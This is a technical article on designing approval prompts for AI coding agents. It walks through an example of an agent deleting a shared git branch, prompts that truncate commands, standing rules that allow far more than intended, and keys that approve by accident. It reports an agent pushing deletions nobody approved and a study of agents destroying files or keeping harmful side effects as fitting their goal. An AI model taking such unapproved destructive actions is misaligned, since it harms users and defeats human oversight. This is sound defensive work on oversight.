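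The test that came with the fix is easy to copy. It creates a request with the call identifier `call-parent` and the approval identifier `approval-subcommand`, simulates the `y` key, and checks that the outgoing approval carries the approval identifier. A test with two equal identifiers would have passed before the fix. A phone client for Codex had a similar mismatch, in which the server filed requests under one identifier and the app replied with another. In November 2025, motonari728 (2025) proposed a fix.

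The mismatch was far less dangerous than the earlier bug in parallel calls. It wasted the user's time because the approval was lost and the command didn't run, while the earlier bug applied one approval to the whole turn and ran commands nobody had agreed to. If builders require an exact match and never fall back to "the current prompt" or "the only pending call", their own mistakes are more likely to lose an approval than to run an unapproved command.

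### Prompts from subagents

An agent can hand part of its task to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. The user usually watches the main conversation and may miss a subagent's question unless it appears there. Since OpenAI's change #9232 in January 2026, Codex has shown subagents' requests in the main terminal. OpenAI called this a "temporary solution" while it worked out the design.

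In the code for fix #11162, Codex asks one kind of subagent's question through the parent session, then passes the answer down to the subagent under the same identifier. If the subagent's work is cancelled first, Codex resolves the question as aborted so that the request doesn't stay open in the parent session. Codex can also send subagents' requests to its automatic reviewer instead of the user.

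OpenCode's main session gathers the pending requests of all its child sessions, according to OpenOxide. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, an approval inside a nested agent appears in the outer run's list of interruptions, and the application resumes the outer run. The agent tool can also require approval, so a user might approve starting the nested agent and later have to approve one of its actions. The second approval is necessary because the user knows little about which commands the nested agent will choose when approving its start.

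Subagents may also keep working in the background after the main agent has finished. The Agent Client Protocol allows permission requests for background work while the session is `idle`, so an editor can't assume that these requests stop when a turn finishes.

### When the situation changes during the wait

The user approves an action based on what the prompt showed, but the affected files and branches may have changed since then. For example, the prompt for C might appear just before lunch, and a colleague might push two new commits to `old-login` while the user is away. If the user then returns and approves the deletion, the same command also removes those commits from the server.

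Under the Agent Client Protocol, the agent program should perform only the operation described in the approved request, and should ask again if the command or its resolved target changes. That would cover a link that now leads to another folder, but it is less clear that it covers C, since the branch name is unchanged. For this case, the agent can propose `git push --force-with-lease=old-login:3f2a91c origin --delete old-login`, which makes Git refuse the deletion if the branch no longer points to `3f2a91c`, the commit it pointed to when the agent checked.

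For a file edit, the harness can record a fingerprint of the file when it prepares the prompt and check that the file still matches just before writing. If the file has changed, the harness should prepare the edit again and request approval again. A command such as `npm test` is harder to check, because another agent could rewrite the project's test script before the user answers the prompt. To detect this, the harness would have to identify the files the command depends on, which it can't do for most commands.

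A hook can change a tool call's input after the call has been checked. Anthropic documents that, in auto mode, Claude Code can deny a call whose input changed this way after the server's reviewing model examined it. Calls that a person approves need the same protection. Before it draws the prompt, the harness should apply any hooks that change the input, and it should then run exactly the version the user saw.

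A time limit, such as Claude Code's countdown for critical removals, reduces these problems because the situation has less time to change. But a short limit can expire and block an action that the user wanted but was still considering, so the countdown should stop when the user starts to respond.

The message the model receives after a timeout also matters, because "the user refused" suggests that the agent should find another approach, while "nobody answered" leaves open whether the action was acceptable. OpenAI's Codex reports timeouts of its automatic reviewer separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The same distinction would be useful when a person is asked for approval, provided that the call stays unapproved after either a timeout or a refusal.

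### Sessions with no person present

A scheduled job or script has nobody to answer a prompt, so it would be blocked forever if the wait had no limit. Claude Code's command `claude -p` runs a task without an interactive session. From version 2.1.302, these runs and those through Anthropic's Agent SDK start in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another. Claude Code then denies every call that needs approval, unless an allow rule, a hook or a program supplied by the developer approves it. Before that version, some of these runs could start in auto mode, for example when the developer had turned telemetry off, so a script written for the old behaviour may have more calls denied after an upgrade.

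Rivet's *Approvals* describes agentOS, a system that approves all of an agent's permission requests by default. Developers can change this policy from `allow_all` to `reject_all` or `ask` when they open a session. With `ask`, agentOS records each request so that an application can present it to a person. Listening to the session's events doesn't turn on `ask`, so a developer could connect an approval screen to those events and find that agentOS had already approved everything. Rivet keeps file and network permissions for the virtual machine separate from this policy, which limits the damage to what the machine can reach. But if the machine can reach the team's git server with working credentials, that limit doesn't stop C.

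Denial is the better default for a nightly branch cleanup. The fetch and the tests can run under narrow allow rules, and the agent can list the deletions it wasn't allowed to make. With a saved state, the run could instead pause at C until somebody arrives in the morning, but the harness would need to check the branch again before acting on the answer. A list of refused deletions is simpler, and whoever reads the list can start a new session that checks the current state of the branches.

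## Showing the proposed action and letting the user inspect it

Even if a harness holds call C and attaches the answer to the right request, the user can still delete the team's branch by mistake because the prompt showed too little. To decide, the user needs to know exactly what would run and where, why the agent proposed it, what it would change, and whether anyone could undo it. The harness already has the command and usually the folder, but it has to do extra work to get the rest.

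### Two prompts for call C

A poor prompt for C might look like this:

```
The agent wants to tidy up an old branch.

  git push origin --de…

Allow?
```

The first line is the model's summary, which leaves out the server. The display then cuts the command off just before the part that matters, so a user who glances at it sees `git push origin`, which most developers type every day to upload their work.

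A good prompt takes more room:

```
Delete a branch on the team's server?

  git push origin --delete old-login

Folder          /home/ana/shop
Removes         old-login from origin (git.example.com/shop)
Not in main     3 commits, the latest by Ben on Tuesday
Your copy       deleted earlier in this session
To undo         push commit 3f2a91c again, while a copy still has it
You asked for   "clean up old branches"
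Agent's reason  "old-login looks stale"
```

The harness supplies every line except the last. It can find the three commits by running `git log origin/main..origin/old-login`, a read-only command that lists commits in the server's `old-login` branch but not in its main branch. Call A has just fetched the server's state, so the list is current. The prompt shows the user's words next to the agent's reason, which makes it easier for the user to notice that they didn't mention the server in their request.

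The reason needs its label because it is only the model's claim, and a persuasive claim can sway a person as well as an automatic reviewer. But the reason can also expose a mistake. Someone who knows Ben is still working on the login page will see that "looks stale" is wrong.

No harness can work out the effects of every command. Prompts that list specific effects make sense for the few actions that always need a person's approval, such as pushes and deletions on a server. For all other actions, the prompt should state that the effects are unknown, since a user may assume there are none if the prompt doesn't mention them.

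### What current prompts show

Claude Code's prompts show the description, the command and the line about approval. Since version 2.1.75, according to Anthropic, they also show the source of any hook that forced the prompt. In OpenOxide's reading of the source code, a Codex request includes the command, the folder and an optional reason, which the terminal prints in italics above the command. OpenCode prints a description and the full command, and Aider prints the command in bold above its question. As described, none of these prompts has a standard line for what the command would change or how to reverse it.

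Wang and colleagues sorted the prompts in their survey by how much information each prompt gives the user. The table gives examples from the products they examined, including the agents Manus and Devin.

| What the prompt shows | Examples |
|---|---|
| A bare question such as "Allow this action?" | ChatGPT Actions, Manus |
| The raw command or call | Claude Code's command prompts |
| The command and an explanation of the risk | Gemini CLI, when it asks for wider permissions |
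| A diff (a display of the lines that would change) | Claude Code's file edits, Devin's code reviews |
| An outline plan | Devin |
| A summary that expands on request | GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

The survey found that file edits and plans have the richest displays, while prompts for single commands show the least information. It also says that single-command prompts dominate in production, but this is partly an impression, because the survey counted product designs from public documentation rather than the prompts users see. It classifies Claude Code's command prompts as raw text, although the current ones include a description.

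The harness can preview a file edit because it has both the old text and the new text, but it can't show the effects of a shell command before the command runs.

### Diffs, full-screen views and plans

Suppose the agent proposes to change the line in a project's settings that defines its tests. A unified diff puts the old line above the new one:

```diff
-  "test": "jest"
+  "test": "jest && node scripts/reset-db.js"
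```

A side-by-side diff shows the old file on the left and the new one on the right. This makes a long rewrite easier to follow, but each version gets only half the width. According to OpenOxide, OpenCode shows diffs side by side when the terminal is more than 120 characters wide and uses a unified diff otherwise, though a setting can force the unified view. OpenCode also colours the code according to the file type.

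Codex colours shell commands too, which helps the reader see where a quoted string ends and the next command begins. For file edits, it starts with a summary of the files and the number of changes in each. Ctrl+A opens the request in a full-screen view, which is useful for a long diff. In OpenCode, Ctrl+F does the same for diffs.

Without a scrolling view, a long prompt can run off the bottom of the terminal. Docker's agent had this problem with its forms for requesting information from the user, who could not see or reach the clipped part. In April 2026, dgageot (2026) put the body of the form in a scrolling area, limited to 80% of the terminal's height and at most 40 rows, and kept the title visible above it and the list of keys visible below. The same layout would suit an approval prompt, because the user could scroll through a long command while the question stays visible.

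The source code of *deepseek-tui 0.8.7*, another terminal agent, describes a prompt that always fills the screen and varies with the stakes, with a separate version for harmless actions such as reads. This seems a good use of space if the agent classifies actions correctly. But if it classifies a deletion as harmless, the calmer design will mislead the user further.

Plans are longer and mostly prose, so a text editor suits them better than a dialog. In Claude Code, Ctrl+G opens the proposed plan in the user's default editor, and Anthropic says the user can change it there before the agent proceeds. In the branch example, the user could delete the step about the server and add "local branches only". The agent's later tool calls still go through the ordinary checks.

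Users who let an agent edit files without asking need a way to inspect the edits afterwards. *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that in early September 2026 Claude Code gained a panel, opened with `/diff`, for reviewing changes alongside the session. The panel can't replace an approval prompt for C, because C changes no file in the project.

### Commands cut short or scrolled away

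In *Approval only showing start of command*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user describes a prompt that showed only the first part of a command, which activated a Python environment. The prompt left out `&&` and a second command, which also ran, since its output appeared in the session. OpenAI's AI support agent called this a known limitation, though a chatbot's reply is weak evidence that OpenAI knew about it. The agent also advised against approving any command that the user can't see in full.

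Long text can also break the layout. A user on Google's developer forum reports in *UI Issue* that long PowerShell commands don't wrap in an agent's approval window, and that a longer list of options can push the Submit button out of reach. In *agent*, Leal, Mickley-Doyle and colleagues added a line count to the end of any multi-line command in the Zed editor, so that the user would know there was more to read. They conceded that the count might not be visible by default.

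In September 2025, Codex tried moving the full command from the approval dialog to the conversation history, leaving only the reason and the instructions in the dialog (Rose, 2025, *tui*). This gave very long commands enough room, but users had to look in one place for the command and in another for the question. OpenOxide's undated reading of the code describes a different layout, in which the prompt shows the command and lets the user open the full-screen view.

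The same change shortened Codex's record of each decision to the first line of the command, up to 80 characters. That is reasonable for a note in the history if the full command stays nearby. Truncation is a bigger problem for standing approvals, which keep taking effect after the user has forgotten them. In *Allowlist still visually truncates long commands*, a Cursor user complains that the editor's list of allowed commands cuts off long ones. A reply confirms that the full text is stored in an internal database and suggests keeping the list in a text file instead.

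Scrolling can hide the context even when the command fits on screen. SynapseAI's *Auto-scroll hides context when permission dialog appears* summarizes Claude Code's GitHub issue 34354, in which output kept scrolling as a prompt appeared and pushed the agent's explanation off screen. It suggests approving common tools in advance, while acknowledging that this defeats the purpose. Scrolling back by hand may not help. In *Antigravity/Gemini CLI auto scroll*, a user of Google's terminal agents reports that the view jumps back to the newest output after a few seconds, so the user has to keep moving the scroll wheel to read older text.

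These are individual complaints, several of them undated, and the makers may have since fixed the faults. The remedies are simple enough to adopt anyway. The prompt should include the reason so that the user doesn't have to rely on earlier text, and automatic scrolling should stop as soon as the user scrolls up.

Claude Code's `/permissions` screen lists recently blocked calls and lets the user approve them. Anthropic reports that since 30 October 2026, the user can't approve a call there without being able to read it in full, even if the only obstacle is that the terminal is too short to show it. Similarly, in ordinary prompts, Claude Code offers a standing approval only if the prompt can show everything the approval would allow.

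Claude Code always prompts the user before running a command over 10,000 characters, because the command is too long for it to analyse. Anthropic's documentation gives no length limit for one-time approvals. On a terminal 80 characters wide, 10,000 characters fill 125 lines, or about five screens of 24 lines each. Few people will read that carefully in the middle of a task. A harness could instead return the call to the agent and ask for several shorter commands.

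An attacker can also write text that looks harmless on screen but does something else, so the harness should render everything in the prompt safely.

### Running exactly what the user approved

A complete display protects the user only if the harness then runs what it displayed. Between the model's reply and the action, software may fill in default values, convert arguments to other types or rewrite them. UK AISI's guide to Inspect describes a strict way to handle these changes.

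Suppose a tool called `delete_branch` takes one structured argument with two fields, `branch` and `remote`, and `remote` defaults to `origin`. The model supplies only the branch name, `old-login`.

1. Inspect checks the argument against the tool's schema and converts it to the type that the tool expects. This adds the default, `origin`.
2. Inspect writes the converted argument out as JSON and presents that for approval, so the person sees the server as well as the branch.
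3. If the person approves, Inspect rebuilds the argument from the approved JSON and passes the rebuilt version to the tool.

If Inspect had shown the model's original text, the person would have approved a deletion without seeing where it would happen. When a value can't be recovered from its printed form, such as a password whose type prints it as asterisks, Inspect reports an error and doesn't run the call.

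Inspect also lets programs act as approvers. A program can change a call's arguments, but only by returning a new call with the decision "modify". If the new call names a different function, Inspect runs neither version and that part of the test fails. If the program instead alters the call it received and then approves it, Inspect doesn't run the call. A human approver at the terminal can't edit calls.

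In Inspect, a developer can give each tool a view, a small function that displays the call to the approver. By default, Inspect prints the tool's name and arguments, which are hard to read when one argument is a long script. The views for its shell and Python tools show the code as a highlighted block. A view can also add context, such as the text surrounding a proposed edit.

If the view fails with an error, Inspect rejects the call and returns the error to the model rather than showing the approver a plainer version. That suits an evaluation, where a rejected call does little harm. An interactive product might reasonably fall back on the raw arguments, which are exact even if hard to read, but it shouldn't accept an answer until the prompt has fully rendered.

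However, a view can omit an argument without failing. UK AISI's sample view for the shell tool displays a single argument, `cmd`. If a developer copied it for a tool that also took the name of a server to run on, the approver would see the command but not the server. Developers should test that every argument appears in the views they write.

Making a command easier to read can also make it less exact. An example that accompanies a November 2025 change to Codex, Lin (2025), in *[app-server] feat*, records a command as `/bin/zsh -lc 'touch /tmp/should-trigger-approval'` and stores a parsed version that begins at `touch`. The parsed version is easier to read, but the full command shows that a login shell will start first and load the user's startup files. A prompt could show the parsed version first if the full command is easy to see, but the approval has to apply to the full command.

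### Commands that hide their effects

Users may not know what a command does even when the prompt shows it exactly and in full. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks like a routine installation step, but a user who approves it approves all the code in the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

The example comes from a study of 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their file access. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, led by Claude Code with 97 and Codex with 61. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with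 confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses not shown to cause damage.

To find the causes, they labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its output and refined the definitions. User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. These add up to more than 105, so the two groups overlap.

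So uninformative prompts contributed to about one in nine of the 290 reports. The reports include weaknesses as well as accidents, and people don't report approvals that go well, so this isn't the share of accidents that uninformative prompts cause. The figure may also understate the problem. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to approve everything automatically, and those users then appear in the group of 80.

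Other counts from the study support two lines of the good prompt for C. Of the incidents and attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project, which a user might catch by checking the folder and the target. Of the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully repair, and another 29% took substantial effort to fix. Users therefore need to know before they answer whether they could undo the action.

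Zhong and colleagues also show how an approval prompt can obscure a trivial change. They asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file. Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement with `sed -i` (a command that edits a file in place) and searched the file for the result. The script's only effect was to change one line, which a diff would have shown at a glance.

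Until 22 October 2026, Claude Code showed something like that diff for `sed -i` commands, presenting them as simulated file edits. They now get the standard command prompt and run as written, and Claude Code's `/rewind` command no longer restores the files they change. Anthropic's changelog doesn't include a reason, but a simulation can differ from what the real program does, in which case the user has approved a different edit from the one that was made. The new prompt is harder to read, however. A harness could make the prompt both accurate and readable by asking for approval of the exact command and showing the expected diff underneath, labelled as a prediction.

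Call D, like `python3 setup.py`, doesn't show what it will run. If the agent had made the edit in the earlier diff, `npm test` would also run a script that resets a database, yet the prompt for D would still read `npm test`. The harness can look up the definition and print it under the command. That shows `node scripts/reset-db.js` but not what the script contains, so the user still has to open the file or trust it.

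Zhong and colleagues propose letting such commands run and then asking the user to approve their effects. Their system, YoloFS, is a Linux filesystem placed between the agent and the user's real files. When a command writes, deletes or renames something, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. At the end of the session, the user sees the net changes and either commits or discards them. In the paper's example of a malicious script, the user can see in the review that a stranger's key was added to the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine, which they could not have seen from the command `./evil.sh` alone.

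Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS stops the command before the read and asks, for example, whether to allow access to `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, the user's private login key. A developer can answer without knowing anything about the script that caused the request.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent judged that the changes fit its goal, and YoloFS held them for the user to review. The user could still have rejected them, but might overlook such changes in a long list. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed the user less.

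This approach would also let the user inspect and discard the result of B, which only changes files in the `.git` folder. It can't hold back C, because the branch that C deletes is on another machine.

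## Choosing the answers and the keys

A user who has read the good prompt for C can still allow more than they intended. "Yes" might cover this one deletion, every push until the program closes, or every push on the machine from now on. Users can't reliably tell which from the label. In Claude Code, "don't ask again" allows matching shell commands in later sessions, but file edits only until the session ends. In Aider, according to OpenOxide, choosing "Don't ask again" saves a refusal.

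### What each answer commits the user to

A one-time approval of C deletes `old-login` from the server and allows nothing else. Every wider answer is a standing approval, which also allows later matching calls, and each product decides what counts as a match. Codex can remember approval for a set of files or a network host for the rest of the session. OpenAI used to define a session approval for commands as covering an identical command in the same folder. In early 2026, OpenAI's change #12758 redefined it as covering future prompts "in the same session-scoped approval cache", which gives a developer little idea of what the user has agreed to.

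A permanent approval usually covers every command that starts with the same words. Claude Code shows the pattern in the option, as in "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". Since version 2.1.247, some of its shell prompts also offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and leaves later decisions to the reviewing model. Switching commits the user to more than most single rules would. Anthropic omits the option when an ask rule or a hook forced the prompt, because auto mode would still show those prompts.

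Rejecting C keeps the branch, though products differ on whether the agent then continues. A rejection is more useful when it includes an instruction. In Claude Code, the user can move to No, press Tab and type "only delete local branches", and the agent continues with that text as the reason for the refusal.

Claude Code also accepts a comment on Yes, but sends it to the model only after running the action. If a user approves C with the comment "only if Ben has merged it", the branch is deleted before the model receives the condition, so conditions belong in a comment on No.

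This feature doesn't let the user edit the command, although the prompt's footer calls it "Tab to amend". None of the command prompts in the table below allows editing. A user who wants a different command has to reject the call with an instruction and wait for a new call. This is slower than editing, but it keeps the model's context accurate. If a harness let the user change the branch name in C without adding the change to that context, the model would continue as if `old-login` no longer existed.

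The person at the keyboard is sometimes the wrong one to decide. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.approval*, the reference for approvals in Inspect, lists five possible decisions: approve, modify, reject, terminate and escalate, which passes the tool call to another approver. By default, Inspect offers a human operator only approve, reject and terminate, but a developer can change the list. Escalation would suit C, since Ben wrote the latest commit on the branch and knows whether anyone still needs it.

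Codex handles this with the `approvals_reviewer` setting rather than an answer to the prompt. The setting sends eligible prompts to either the user or the automatic reviewer. The user can overrule that reviewer by typing `/approve`, which, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, makes Codex retry a denied action once.

### Answers and keys in five products

The table covers prompts for shell commands. The Claude Code row is based on Anthropic's documentation, and the rows for Codex, OpenCode and Aider are based on OpenOxide's reading of their source code.

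| Product | Answers | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, autumn 2026 | Yes; Yes, and don't ask again for a pattern; Yes, and switch to auto mode; No | Arrow keys and Enter; Esc cancels; Tab adds a comment to Yes or No |
| Codex, April 2026 | Yes; Yes, and don't ask again for a prefix; No, and tell Codex what to do differently | Y; P; N or Esc; or arrow keys and Enter |
| OpenCode, April 2026 | Allow once; Allow always; Reject | Left and Right, or H and L, then Enter; Esc rejects |
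| Aider, April 2026 | Yes; No; Skip all; Don't ask again | Y, N, S or D, then Enter; Enter alone means yes |
| Inspect | Approve; Reject; Terminate | UK AISI's reference lists the answers without keys |

Some of these answers appear only at certain prompts. Codex offers P only if it has a one-line prefix to propose. At prompts about file edits or network access, it replaces P with A, which allows those files or that host for the session. Aider offers "Skip all" only when there are several commands.

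Before change #12758, each program that displayed Codex's prompts had to work out the available answers from other fields in the request. As a result, the terminal never offered session approval for scripts that came with a skill (a package of instructions for the agent). Codex can now send an ordered list of answers with the request. Other builders should do the same, because the part of the harness that enforces the answers determines which ones can work.

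### Single letters or a list

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Customize keyboard shortcuts* listed Y or Enter as the keys for accepting Claude Code's approval prompts and N or Esc for declining them. Since version 2.1.280, Y and N no longer answer these prompts by default.

Letter keys are quick, and Y means "yes" wherever that option appears on the screen. But a user who is typing when the prompt opens can answer it by accident. Letters also depend on the keyboard layout. With a Russian layout active, the key marked Y on a US keyboard types н, so the user can't answer a prompt that accepts only `y` without switching layouts. Arrow keys and Enter work on every layout.

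Users learn the positions of options in a list, which can lead to mistakes when the options change. At an ordinary Claude Code command prompt, the second option is "don't ask again". Some prompts offer only a one-time approval, and if they also lack the option to switch modes, the second option is No. Someone used to pressing Down and Enter would create a permanent rule at the first kind of prompt and refuse the request at the second. Builders can reduce this risk by always putting No in the same place and listing standing approvals last.

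An agent can combine the two methods, as Codex does. It would be safer to reserve letter keys for approving once and rejecting, and to make users pick a standing approval from the list. In Codex, a single press of P creates a permanent rule, but this shortcut saves little effort because users should rarely give that answer.

### The highlighted option and the Enter key

Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all list one-time approval first. Lists normally open with the first item highlighted, in which case pressing Enter approves the call.

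Aider's prompt shows its default, `[Yes]`, at the end, and pressing Enter on an empty line runs the command. Aider is stricter when nobody is answering. Its `--yes-always` option automatically approves new files but refuses shell commands, because Aider marks those as needing an explicit yes. According to OpenOxide, that mark doesn't change what Enter does. It would make more sense if it did, so that a shell command ran only after the user typed `y`.

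Defaulting to No everywhere would be a nuisance. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 that would have interrupted the user. If the user had made the same decisions, a default of No would have required at least 713 extra keypresses, and they would soon have learned the longer sequence by heart. It is better to highlight No, or nothing, only for the rare actions that are hard to undo, such as C. The harness has to recognize those actions to do this, but it also has to recognize them to show their effects in the prompt.

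OpenCode asks the user to confirm an answer only when it is "Allow always", the broadest one. A second screen explains that the approval lasts until OpenCode restarts. This adds little work because users need to confirm only once per rule. But users soon learn to press Enter without reading a confirmation that repeats the question, so the screen should give them new information, most importantly which commands the rule will cover.

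### Keys that mean two things

The same key can approve an action at a prompt and do something unrelated elsewhere. The Vim row below is based on *koda-cli 0.2.27*, another terminal agent, whose default keys were copied from Codex's source code.

| Key | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Shift+Tab in Claude Code | Switches the permission mode | Approves the plan, at a plan prompt |
| A in Codex, at a file-edit prompt | With Ctrl, opens the full-screen view | Alone, allows edits to those files for the session |
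| N in Codex | Refuses a command and stops the turn | Declines an MCP server's request for information and lets the work continue |
| P in Codex with Vim mode on | Pastes text in the message box | Allows a command prefix permanently, at a prompt |
| Ctrl+D in Aider | Ends the input, as in most terminal programs | Gives the default answer at a prompt, which is usually yes |

Shift+Tab is the easiest of these to get wrong. In Claude Code, pressing it repeatedly from auto mode switches the session to Manual, `acceptEdits` and plan mode, then back to auto mode. But while a plan prompt is open, Shift+Tab approves the plan and the agent starts editing. A user who dislikes the plan and presses Shift+Tab to leave plan mode would therefore approve it by mistake. Anthropic tells users to press Esc before pressing Shift+Tab.

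Before Claude Code version 2.1.235, Shift+Tab could also approve an action the user was trying to refuse. If a user pressed it at a file prompt while typing a reason for refusing in the comment field under No, Claude Code discarded the comment and allowed the action for the rest of the session. The key now only closes the field.

Because of the clash over A in Codex, a careful user who tries to open the whole diff with Ctrl+A but doesn't quite hold down Ctrl will approve the edits unread, along with later edits to the same files. A builder can find most such clashes by listing every key that works outside the prompt and checking what each one does inside it. A key that does something harmless elsewhere should not approve anything in the prompt.

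### Letting users change the keys

Claude Code reads custom keys from `keybindings.json` and applies changes without a restart. Users who miss the `y` and `n` keys can bind them again. But Anthropic warns that the letters will then also work in dialogs that don't ask a yes-or-no question and never show the letters, because those dialogs use the same accept and cancel actions. Users who created the file with the `/keybindings` command before version 2.1.280 still have both letters, because the file contains the old defaults. Pressing `y` can therefore have different results for two people running the same version.

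In Codex, the `/keymap` command changes or removes a shortcut and saves the result in the configuration file. The defaults copied in *koda-cli* define separate actions for approving once, for the session and for a prefix, so a cautious user should be able to remove the key for permanent approvals and keep the others. According to notes in the same code, Codex checks custom keys for conflicts, so a user can't assign one key to two actions in the same place.

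Terminals limit which key bindings a program can offer. Ctrl+M and Enter send the same character in most terminals, so binding Ctrl+M to "reject" would either fail or turn Enter into a refusal. Claude Code reserves Ctrl+M for that reason, and it also reserves Ctrl+C and Ctrl+D. The prompt should display the current keys, since a hint that still reads "Y" after the user has changed that key is worse than no hint.

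### The protocol's four kinds of answer

In an editor's prompt, the Agent Client Protocol gives each answer a label for the user and one of four standard kinds:

| Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `allow_once` | Permits the current call and nothing else |
| `allow_always` | Permits the current call and stores the answer for later ones |
| `reject_once` | Refuses the current call and nothing else |
| `reject_always` | Refuses the current call and stores the answer for later ones |

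The kinds are only hints that help the editor choose an icon or a style. The protocol doesn't define how long a stored answer lasts or which later calls it covers. An editor that replaces the agent's label with "Always" could therefore hide the only description of what the user is agreeing to.

OpenCode's terminal dialog requires a second confirmation when the user chooses "always". When OpenCode runs behind an editor, it offers "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Reject", and passes the editor's reply straight to its server, so the second confirmation apparently disappears unless the editor adds its own.

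Agent programs don't have to offer all four kinds. In *ACP: add reject_always permission option*, a request on Cursor's forum, a user points out that Cursor's command-line agent offers the first three but not `reject_always`. The user complains that it "gets tedious fast in long sessions", because people have to refuse an unwanted tool every time the agent tries it. *vtcode-acp 0.121.0*, part of another coding agent, offers all four.

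The request for a standing refusal seems reasonable. If allowing everything takes one keypress and refusing everything takes dozens, an annoyed user is more likely to allow everything. Mistakenly refusing everything is also safer than mistakenly allowing everything, because a wrongly blocked call usually only causes a delay.

In Claude Code and Codex, users can set a standing refusal by writing a rule, but not by answering the prompt to approve a command. A Claude Code user can open `/permissions` while the agent is working and add a deny rule, which takes effect from the agent's next tool call. In Codex, a rule can mark a command as `forbidden` and include a reason. OpenAI's *Rules* recommends using the reason to suggest an alternative, which gives the model a better option than trying the same thing in another form.

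### How far "always allow git push" reaches

Suppose the agent asks to run `git push origin login-fix`, an ordinary upload. The user chooses "don't ask again", and the harness saves a rule for commands that begin with `git push`. The table applies the documented matching rules for Claude Code in Manual mode and for Codex, assuming the user has no other rules.

| Later command | What it does | Claude Code, `git push *` | Codex, prefix `git push` |
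|---|---|---|---|
| `git push` | Uploads the current branch | Runs | Runs |
| `git push origin --delete old-login` (call C) | Deletes the shared branch | Runs | Runs |
| `git push origin :old-login` | Deletes the same branch, written another way | Runs | Runs |
| `git push --force origin main` | Can discard colleagues' commits from the main branch | Runs | Runs |
| `git push --all https://git.example.net/copy.git` | Uploads every branch to a different server | Runs | Runs |
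| `timeout 30 git push origin --delete old-login` | Call C with a time limit | Runs | Not covered |
| `git -C . push origin --delete old-login` | Call C with the folder specified | Not covered | Not covered |
| `git push origin main && rm -rf build` | Uploads the main branch, then deletes a folder | Not covered | Not covered |

The user meant to allow the first command but also allowed at least four others, three of which can do serious harm to the team. The rule also fails to match some commands that do exactly what C does, because both products compare a command's text, not its effect. Claude Code ignores certain prefixes such as `timeout`, so its rule matches slightly more commands. Both products split a simple chain of commands and check each part, so approving pushes doesn't also approve the `rm` in the last row.

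The rule's location matters as much as its pattern. Claude Code saves it in `.claude/settings.local.json` at the root of the git repository, and it applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository. Codex saves it in `~/.codex/rules/default.rules` in the user's home folder, so a rule saved during a hobby project also applies in an employer's repository. An `allow` rule in Codex also lets the command run outside the sandbox, so one keypress removes both the prompt and the sandbox for that command. OpenCode discards the rule when it restarts, which seems the best default of the three.

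A rule can allow much more than `git push`. In *Claude Code (Part 4)*, haddley reports choosing "don't ask again" in January 2026 when Claude Code first ran `pwsh`, the command that starts PowerShell. Claude Code then saved a rule allowing every `pwsh` command in the project, which, like an allow rule for Python, approves almost anything. If the user gives a standing approval to a chain of commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five.

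Narrower rules help only in some products. In Claude Code, a rule without a `*` matches one exact command, so `git push origin main` allows only that upload. Codex treats every pattern as a prefix, so `git push origin main` would also allow `git push origin main :old-login`, which uploads the main branch and deletes `old-login`.

A user can instead keep the broad approval and add a rule that asks about deletions. A Claude Code ask rule for `git push *--delete*` takes priority over the allow rule, so C would prompt again. But the rule misses `git push origin :old-login`, which also deletes a branch, and any list of ways to write a deletion will probably have gaps. In Codex, the strictest matching rule applies, and `codex execpolicy check` shows which rules match a given command, so users can at least test their rules before relying on them.

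Some options can make a routine command like `git push` destructive, so for such commands a harness should offer to remember approval only for the exact command. It needn't offer to remember approval for C at all, because the approval would be useless once the branch is gone.

### When a new approval settles calls already waiting

A standing approval can also apply to requests that are already waiting. OpenCode rechecks pending requests after "Allow always", so a user who gives that answer to an upload while C is waiting also approves C. In OpenOxide's account, OpenCode also removes the approved request from the interface, so the user may never see it. A request that involves several patterns goes through only if the rules cover all of them, but C involves just one.

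A harness can produce the same result without rechecking anything. If it handles calls in order and checks the rules only when it reaches each call, a rule saved at the first prompt will already apply to C. Limiting new rules to "later" calls prevents this only if "later" means calls that the model proposes after the user has answered. The harness could record when the user created each rule and still ask about any call that was already waiting at that time.

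For a queue of twenty similar file edits, however, settling the whole queue is what the user wants. The second confirmation is a natural place to offer this, because the harness knows at that point exactly which waiting calls the rule would release:

```
Always allow commands that start with "git push"?

Lasts until        you restart the program
Would also run now
  git push origin --delete old-login

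> Go back
  Allow later pushes, but ask about this one
  Allow all of them
```

In this invented example, "Go back" comes first, so a user who presses Enter out of habit returns to the original prompt. Most users who chose "always" wanted to stop answering questions about routine uploads. The middle option lets them do that, but it needs a narrower rule to stop the next deletion.

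## Rejecting, cancelling and quitting: what happens to the remaining actions

Answering "no" can refuse calls that the user hasn't seen, just as "always" can approve them. If the user refuses C while D is still pending, the harness needs a rule for whether the refusal also covers D and whether the agent continues.

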